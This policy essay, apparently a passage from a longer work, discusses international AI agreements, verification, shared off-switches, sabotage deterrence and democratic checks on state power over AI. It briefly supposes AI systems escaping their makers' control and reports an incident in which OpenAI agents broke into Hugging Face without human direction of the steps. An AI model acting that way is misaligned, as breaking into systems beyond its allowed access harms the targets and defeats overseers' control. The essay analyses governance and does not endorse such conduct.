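Governments in the top row expect a model built in secret to escape its maker's control, so they gain nothing by cheating and would comply without inspectors. Governments in the bottom row expect a takeoff to turn a few months' lead into lasting dominance. Governments may therefore agree that AI is advancing quickly but disagree about whether a treaty could hold, because they disagree about who would control the resulting AI.

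Breaches also have to be detected early enough for the complying state to catch up. If AI had automated most research, detecting a breach after three months might be too late.

### What verification would require

A state that counted all its own AI chips honestly would still have to convince its rivals that it had not hidden any. Barnett identifies military data centres as a particular difficulty, since a government may refuse to admit foreign inspectors. Governments that expected a ban might also stockpile chips.

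If states disconnected their chips because they did not trust the monitoring, inspectors from rival states could confirm that the hardware had no power.

Inspectors would also need to look for secret research. Few people can currently improve on the most advanced AI systems, so rivals might notice if a government recruited many of them. Barnett warns that watching for recruitment would stop working once AI systems could do the research themselves. A country would then need few scientists for a secret project, though it would still have to hide the chips.

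An agreement could work without a few small countries if other states put enough diplomatic or economic pressure on them, but it would fail if a state with many untracked chips refused to join.

### What the nuclear treaties show

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites and had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Hostile states can therefore accept intrusive inspection when each is more worried about the other's weapons than about being inspected.

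Negotiations on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty began in 1981 and broke down for over a year before succeeding in 1987, which is a long time by the standards of AI. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

Inspectors could count missiles, and a destroyed missile could not be used again, but a state may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy of an AI model. Private companies also own the leading models and sell them to hundreds of millions of people, whereas missiles had no civilian customers.

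Nuclear material is a closer comparison for AI chips. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries can use uranium to generate electricity while international inspectors check that none goes into weapons. Inspectors could similarly let data centres run existing models while checking for large training runs. The nuclear system has slowed the spread of weapons but not stopped it. North Korea joined the treaty, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A few such failures may be tolerable if the aim is to slow a technology down, but even one could be unacceptable if a single AI system could escape human control.

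### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have found it easier to agree on narrow uses of AI than on its development. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which did not require either country to accept inspectors or slow any company.

A hotline for AI incidents would also require little of either side, and its main use would be to prevent misunderstandings. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, without any person directing the individual steps. If they had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the US government. US officials could use the hotline to explain what had happened, which could help both sides contain the incident.

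However, officials using the hotline would have to know the facts. OpenAI took about two months to understand its own incident, so officials in Washington could not have explained it at the time. Beijing might also doubt an honest explanation, because a government that had ordered an attack would have reason to blame an AI system. Shared logs or a technical investigator accepted by both governments would make the hotline more useful.

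Competition over chips works in the opposite direction. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and the US rule of 19 November 2026 can now require a licence for this. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

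If that is right, the rule could slow a leading Chinese developer more than any international agreement has. But it restrains only one side, and gives Beijing reason to suspect that American proposals for mutual restraint are meant to preserve an American lead. It also puts data centres in other countries under American licensing, and those countries cannot be sure what the rules will be. European leaders worry that Washington could change any part of its export policy in a deal with China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*.

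### China's control of its own companies

China shows that a state can have strong control over technology companies without democratic control. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators shortly before. Ant then restructured its business under the regulators' supervision.

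AI companies face similar authority. China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require providers of public services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials can ask about training data and order providers to suspend a service. The rules also require AI output to reflect "core socialist values", so the state uses the same powers to protect users and to censor what they read. Chinese voters cannot remove the officials who apply the rules, and no independent court can overrule the Communist Party's leaders.

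Beijing has used even this power mainly to control what the public sees. The 2023 measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, a gap similar to the one in the EU's law. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to catch up with American ones and has let them publish the weights of their best models. It could forbid the next release, but it cannot recall models that people abroad have already downloaded.

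Because China lacks democratic checks, it might be able to halt AI development faster than a democracy could, but other governments might find it harder to trust that the halt would hold. If an American company broke an international limit, an employee, a court case or a newspaper might reveal it. Chinese employees and journalists would take much greater risks by revealing a violation, so foreign governments would have to rely more on inspectors and satellites. Chinese officials also have reason to doubt American commitments, because a president can abandon those made by a predecessor.

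### Shared off-switches and the threat of sabotage

Some proposals would give several states joint power to stop AI. MIRI's "off switch" would let countries halt dangerous projects worldwide. Chips that need a renewable licence to run could be one way to build it, if several governments had to approve renewals.

The designers would have to decide how many governments must agree to use the switch. In another invented example, five governments share the switch, and each independently has an 80% chance of voting to use it in a real emergency. They would use it in only 33% of emergencies if all five had to agree, but in 94% if three were enough. Now suppose that each government also has a 5% chance in any year, again independently, of wanting to use the switch without good reason. If any one of them could act alone, the chance of a wrongful stop would be 23% a year, compared with about 0.1% if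 three had to agree.

Real governments would not vote independently, since allies share intelligence and pressure one another. Still, a majority rule could be more reliable and safer than either letting any single state block a shutdown or letting any single state order one, and it would give countries without AI companies a real vote. The main objection is that the United States and China would have to let others switch off their computers, including those that serve their armed forces, and neither has offered to do so. Hackers who gained control of enough votes could also shut down hospitals and banks that run on the same chips.

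*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a harsher approach called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which requires neither a treaty nor the rival's consent. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, through physical attacks on data centres. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to interfere. The approach relies on large data centres being visible and vulnerable.

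Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is less like nuclear deterrence than the name "mutual assured AI malfunction" suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so governments must judge how close a secret project is to success. Even with access inside Anthropic, METR's staff needed eleven weeks to estimate the company's speed-up. A government that misjudged a rival's progress would either act too late or risk starting a war over a false alarm.

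Bombing a data centre would also not destroy a finished model if its owner had a copy elsewhere. As AI research came to depend less on a few enormous training runs, saboteurs would have to find more targets and would be less likely to stop the work. The threat of attack might give governments time to negotiate, but it would encourage each side to hide and scatter its projects, which would make any later agreement harder to verify. Countries that hosted data centres for the great powers could be attacked in a contest over models they did not control.

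## Keeping the power to intervene under democratic control

A government that can switch off a dangerous AI system can also switch off a harmless one that its opponents use. It can hold back one company's model while allowing a rival's, or keep the strongest systems for its own agencies. None of this takes extra technology, because the tools that block a hacker's account can also block a critic's.

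Events in 2026 raised concerns about all three. A federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline in June but left comparable models alone. Under an executive order from the same month, officials may receive a new model up to 30 days before the public does. The government gave a security reason each time, and outsiders had little way to check it.

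### The narrow corridor

A state can endanger freedom by being too weak as well as by being too strong. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply this idea to artificial general intelligence, by which they mean a system that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. (Justin Bullock, the lead author, is not the Charlie Bullock who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*.)

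The phrase "narrow corridor" comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The corridor lies between the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order, provide services or protect rights, and the "despotic Leviathan", a state so strong that it suppresses the people it governs. They argue that liberty survives only in this corridor, where the state can enforce the law and society can make the state obey it.

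The corridor is narrow because officials and private groups keep trying to gain power, and because new technology can shift the balance between them. Bullock and colleagues cite research on industrialisation, which brought workers together in factories and made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. Democratic governments adapted with social insurance and formal collective bargaining. By the same reasoning, a government that used AI for work people now do would have less to fear from a strike.

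AI could push a country towards despotism by making people easier to watch. Police usually look through camera footage after a crime, but an AI system could analyse all of it continuously. Officials could then punish every minor offence, although legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that police would use discretion. US regulators applied traffic law this strictly to software in 2022, when they had Tesla recall driving software that rolled through stop signs, as human drivers often do. Software that makes official decisions also concentrates control, because a few people can direct work that once needed the cooperation of thousands.

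The opposite danger is that powerful AI reaches private groups faster than it reaches governments. Criminals could use it to hide money or invent identities, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than officials could follow.

The power to stop AI systems helps keep a state from becoming too weak, but without checks it also moves the state towards despotism. The corridor is only a metaphor. Nobody can measure where a country stands in it, and a state can be too weak and despotic at the same time. A government might be unable to stop a company's training run while using that company's models to spy on its citizens.

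Power over AI companies is therefore worth separating from power over citizens. Inspecting a large data centre reveals little about what individuals say or do. Blocking a particular group of users requires identifying each user, so the most selective measures can be the most intrusive. Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that analyses data without revealing it, clear legal limits on when officials may override that protection, and continued human oversight of automated decisions. Their proposals are much more general than their diagnosis, and they do not explain how to restrain an official who has the power to order a shutdown.

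### Why a promise of restraint is not enough

Officials who ask for emergency powers generally promise to use them only when necessary. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1985) studied a similar promise in business. He asked why a large firm can't do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. A firm could buy its supplier, leave it alone while things went well, and step in only when that would bring a gain. Williamson called this "selective intervention". If it worked, a merged firm would always do at least as well as the separate firms, and eventually one firm would produce everything.

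That doesn't happen, and Williamson (2009) argues that this is because nobody can rely on the promises involved. He lists four such promises in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*. The last column below extends his argument, which was about the size of firms, to the behaviour of governments.

| Promise inside the firm | Why it can fail | Equivalent for a state that controls AI |
|---|---|---|
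| The buyer lets the supplier keep its earnings | The buyer controls the accounts and can shift costs to the supplier | The state will not use its power to take over a company's models or business |
| The supplier looks after equipment it no longer owns | Neglect comes to light late and is hard to prove | Companies will keep investing in safety and report problems honestly |
| The buyer gives orders only when the benefits exceed the costs | The buyer can misrepresent the circumstances | Officials will stop a system only when the danger justifies it |
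| The buyer reveals the gains from intervening and shares them | The buyer can understate them | Officials will disclose their evidence and what the order achieved |

Suppose a supplier sells its factory cheaply because the buyer promises its manager a share of future earnings. The buyer then lowers the price it pays for the factory's products and raises the factory's overhead charges, so the manager's income collapses even though the buyer has followed the wording of the deal. A sensible supplier expects this and demands more money up front.

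AI companies might similarly hide problems from an unrestrained government that could use them against the companies. Since officials learn most of what they know from the companies, a government that accepted limits on its power might get better information.

The comparison has limits. A supplier can refuse to sell, but a company cannot easily leave the state's jurisdiction, and a government may be able to change the law that restrains it. Democratic governments also face elections, a free press and independent courts. A state can let a judge settle disagreements between its parts, whereas a firm settles disagreements between its divisions itself.

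Williamson argues that each of the four promises will break down unless both sides and an arbitrator have the same information and settling the dispute costs nothing. A court that hears only the government's version cannot tell a real emergency from a pretext.

Some economists think Williamson overstated the case. *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?* (2006), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, quotes his observation that promises of restraint are not "costlessly enforceable". This means restraint can be enforced, but at a cost. For governments, the practical aim is then to make abuse difficult and visible.

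Williamson also warned against comparing real institutions with ideal ones. Critics of an imperfect shutdown law should compare it with what officials would do without it. In June 2026, without such a law, officials used an export law and an unpublished letter.

### Law, reasons and triggers

A statute makes the legislature decide in advance who may intervene and for what purpose. But officials can often stretch an old law to fit a new problem, as the Commerce Department did in June. A new AI statute would restrain them fully only if it also barred them from using older laws this way. Otherwise, officials who could not meet its conditions could go back to export controls.

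Published reasons let outsiders compare orders. If officials act against one company's model, its rivals and the press can ask why a similar model stayed available. The reasons are much more useful if officials publish the standard beforehand. Hoefer points out that the government's testing centre, CAISI, already examines what frontier models can do, but no published standard links its findings to particular restrictions. Without such a standard, officials can decide first and choose suitable reasons later.

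Narrow triggers limit the opportunities for abuse, though they may exclude a danger that nobody foresaw. They can also widen in practice. Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the capability test, which requires only that a model have a dangerous ability, because comparing a model with every other model in the world is much harder.

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that rules move discretion into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger, so even a numerical trigger leaves room for judgement. If the official who wants to act also takes the measurement, a precise number offers little protection. An independent laboratory could take the measurement instead, with the official allowed to act only on its result.

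### Expiry, courts and legislatures

An order with an expiry date lapses unless officials renew it. This works badly when the same people renew it out of habit. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since Jimmy Carter declared it in 1979.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose an unjustified order comes up for renewal every 90 days, or four times a year. If the official who issued it approves each renewal 95% of the time, the order has an 81% chance of surviving all four. If an independent panel decides instead, on the same schedule, and approves an unjustified renewal half the time, the chance falls to about 6%.

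Courts can review an order before or after it takes effect. Requiring approval beforehand offers more protection but delays the order. Review afterwards may come too late to matter, as it did with the June controls. The two courts in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic took about six months to reach opposite decisions. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security.

A workable compromise would let officials issue an order at once but require them to defend it before a judge within days. Courts should also be able to rule on an order after it has ended. Otherwise a government could withdraw each doubtful order just before judgment and continue to claim the power to issue more.

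Reports to the legislature reach people who can change the law or withhold money. They achieve little if they arrive months later, or if the president's party controls the committee and prefers not to ask questions. The law could set a deadline and give the opposition the right to see the report and call a hearing.

The legislature also needs to know when officials decided not to act. A government can favour a company by ignoring its dangerous model, and a list of the orders it issued would not show this. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that supervisors record decisions not to act, so that they can be reviewed later. Their concern was that regulators would be too timid, but the same record would also help to expose favouritism.

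### People who can say no

Committees make it easy to lose track of who is responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose decision records that name a senior person as responsible for each important decision. Naming someone is useful only if it can have consequences, such as a correction, an institutional change or a penalty. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge that person on whether they considered the evidence and answered the warnings, even if the decision turned out badly.

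Too much personal blame distorts decisions. A surgeon judged by death rate can keep it low by refusing the sickest patients. An official who expects punishment for missing a disaster might shut down every doubtful model, while one who expects punishment for disrupting hospitals might never shut one down. Officials should therefore have to justify action and inaction by the same standard. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea.

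They also propose a supervisor inside each laboratory who could stop a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of compute
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a test environment

All the laboratories would contribute to a fund that pays the supervisors, and no laboratory could dismiss its own supervisors. The plan would begin with contracts and later become law. It is modelled on NASA, which requires the teams that check its most critical software to have their own expertise, managers and budget.

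A supervisor who is independent of the company may still depend on the president. If the president could dismiss the supervisor at will, the post would strengthen state control without making it more democratic. But voters could not hold such a powerful official accountable if nobody could dismiss them. Fixed terms, removal only for misconduct and published decisions would reduce both problems. Many countries have a similar arrangement for central banks, in which the legislature sets the goals and independent officials make the individual decisions.

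Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a stop authority nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". Drills can test it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a US system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, around 1960, the system cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department now runs exercises that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes.

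A fast drill shows that people can carry out an order, but not whether they would refuse an improper one. Some exercises could therefore include an order that lacks a legal basis or names a political target. If everyone obeyed it, that would reveal a serious weakness.

### Secrecy

Governments sometimes have good reasons to keep evidence about AI secret. Publishing a working jailbreak would teach people how to use it, and publishing intelligence about a foreign hacker could expose the source. But nearly every check on officials works only if someone who wasn't involved in a decision knows about it.

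Secrecy can weaken democratic control even when a statute, a court and the legislature are all involved, as American surveillance after the 2001 terrorist attacks shows. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, relying on a section of the PATRIOT Act. A special court approved the programme in secret after hearing only the government's side, and officials briefed members of Congress who could not discuss it publicly. The public learned of it in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised it.

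An example with invented values shows why. Suppose an official would gain 3 from an improper order and lose 10 if it came to light. The official should expect a net loss whenever the chance of exposure is above 30%. If secrecy cuts that chance from 50% to 10%, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to more than 30 to deter the official.

| Check | What secrecy does to it | What could still work |
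|---|---|---|
| Statute | Officials can adopt a secret reading of the law | Publish legal interpretations without the sensitive facts |
| Published reasons | The public can't test them | Publish a summary now and the rest on a fixed date |
| Court review | The company can't answer evidence it hasn't seen | Let lawyers with security clearance see it and argue for the company |
| Reports to the legislature | Few members see them, and they can't speak freely | Brief members of every major party, with expert staff |
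| Named person | Nobody outside knows whom to question | Keep the name in a record that a judge can open |

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest letting officials classify the contents of a decision record but never its existence. Officials would also have to give a reason and a time limit for anything they withhold. Journalists and legislators could then count secret orders and notice a sudden rise. They still could not tell whether any particular order was justified, so someone with clearance and no stake in the decision would have to read the record.

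Secrecy also influences which agencies take charge. In *Locked Down*, a commentary from summer 2026, Leicht warns that once AI policy depends on classified information, intelligence agencies can claim that only they know enough to decide. Critics without access to the same information cannot answer them. Leicht notes that the administration planned to classify its decisions about which models count as frontier models and had declined to publish its framework for access to them.

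Leicht's remedies include keeping civilian agencies involved, protecting whistleblowers who work between government and industry, and creating an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines plane crashes. The board can demand evidence but cannot regulate airlines, so it gains no new powers by exaggerating a danger.

### Gradual control without nationalisation

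A government can control an AI company without owning it, by deciding who may use the company's models, when the company may release them, whom it may hire for sensitive work and where it may run its systems. Some analysts call the slow accumulation of such controls "soft nationalisation" and think it more likely than a formal takeover, which would be extremely expensive and would face legal and political resistance. Others reply that a sufficiently frightened government would find a way round those obstacles.

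Leicht describes how the process might unfold. Officials first ask for a say in releases, and companies agree because they fear something worse. In 2026 the government stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations its restricted Mythos model, and OpenAI accepted a limited launch for GPT-5.6. Next, the executive order's voluntary testing scheme makes the NSA important, because the agency helps decide which models the scheme covers. Officials who see a model before release can delay it by taking longer over the tests. Eventually companies have to ask before they release a model, host one or send its weights abroad.

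No single step looks like nationalisation, so a legislature may never debate the whole arrangement. Informal requests are especially hard to challenge, because a company that agrees to one has no order to challenge in court, and its smaller rivals may never learn of the request.

Leicht expects this trend to continue because the security risks are real and governments have the means to respond. The record so far is less one-sided. Commerce lifted its June controls, and the White House insisted that companies need no permission to release a model. But Anthropic's promises about future models outlasted the June order, which fits Leicht's view that some control remains each time the government pulls back.

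Legislators could interrupt the process by requiring officials to put every request to delay or restrict a model in writing and report it to Congress, even if compliance remains voluntary. Leicht's own priority is to pass a minimal law soon, because Congress tends to give the executive more power when it legislates in a crisis. Leicht cites the PATRIOT Act as an example.

### Safeguards for a single state-run project

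The most far-reaching step would be for the government to bring the most advanced AI development into one project under its direct control. It might be able to do this without buying the companies, perhaps by using the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to invoke against Anthropic, to claim so many chips that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this.

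Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is desirable, but sets out how to make one safer. The last column below adds whether each safeguard could restrain the president in charge of the project.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Could it restrain a president? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert board | Congress gives civilians the power to approve or refuse large training runs and uses of a model inside the project | Partly, if the president cannot dismiss its members |
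| Checkpoints | Staff must show that a model is safe before training, after the main training stage, before internal use and before it gets new permissions | Partly, since the board must agree by more than a simple majority |
| Emergency pause | Any technical employee can halt a training run, but a longer pause needs senior approval | Only briefly |
| Special inspector general | Auditors examine whether the safety rules work | Only by exposing misconduct |
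| Dissent process | An employee can object anonymously through a representative, and a panel must settle the issue | Weakly |

Unlike competing companies, a single project could set the point at which work must stop without worrying that a domestic rival would carry on, though foreign rivals would remain. It would also separate the people who estimate the risk from those who manage it, because managers under pressure to finish may persuade themselves that the risk is small.

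The board is the strongest of these safeguards, and also the easiest for a determined president to attack. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing its members much like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of those commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without stating a cause. Earlier that year Trump removed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. How secure similar posts in an AI project would be depends on how willing the courts are to protect them.

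A more basic gap is that the board would judge only whether a model was technically safe, while the president and the wider policy establishment would decide how to use it. A reliable system for identifying the government's critics could therefore pass every checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that the danger of concentrated power deserves serious attention but leaves it outside the report's scope, though the report does list an internal power grab among the crises the project should prepare for.

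For security, the project's data centres would have no connection to outside networks, so the president could halt training only through a designated employee. Congress could likewise require a second official, answerable to a court or to Congress, to agree before the project used its systems on people inside the country. This would be slower, but decisions to investigate citizens seldom need to be made in minutes.

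Congress could also renew the project's funding for only a year at a time and require it to share safe results with hospitals, universities and competing companies. Sharing them would make it harder for the government to keep the benefits to itself. Weights and dangerous research methods would have to stay secret, so someone independent of the project would need to decide what was safe to share.

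### What majorities can settle

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In the September poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, half of US adults said development should be paused. In another September poll, by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

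These questions measure different things. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and want better testing, higher taxes on data centres or nothing from the government. "Somewhat concerned" includes people who rarely think about the subject. Even support for a pause leaves open who would have to stop, for how long, and whether other countries would too. The 14-point gap between "too fast" and "should be paused" comes from two separate polls, so it is only a rough sign that some people want a slowdown but not a halt.

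A majority can legitimately decide how much risk a country should accept, how much economic growth or medical progress to give up for more safety, and which public body should hold the power to intervene. Experts have no special authority over these choices. A poll can guide them only if its questions describe the costs and the institution as well as the goal, because many people who support a pause might oppose giving the current president the power to impose one.

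A majority vote cannot settle whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon, because that depends on evidence. Public support also does not make it lawful to punish an unpopular company or block a political group's access to AI, since courts and constitutional rights exist partly to protect people the majority dislikes.

Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI could give voters a more continuous say. A personal AI system, or "digital twin", might learn someone's views and express them on questions the person has no time to study. They suggest a twin that was right 99% of the time might be a reasonable stand-in, but they worry about its accuracy and about what people would lose by handing over their part in politics. The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. If 100 million voters used twins and the mistaken 1% all leaned the same way, a million votes would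 go to the wrong side. Any company or official who could influence the twins would then have a say in who has the power to switch them off.
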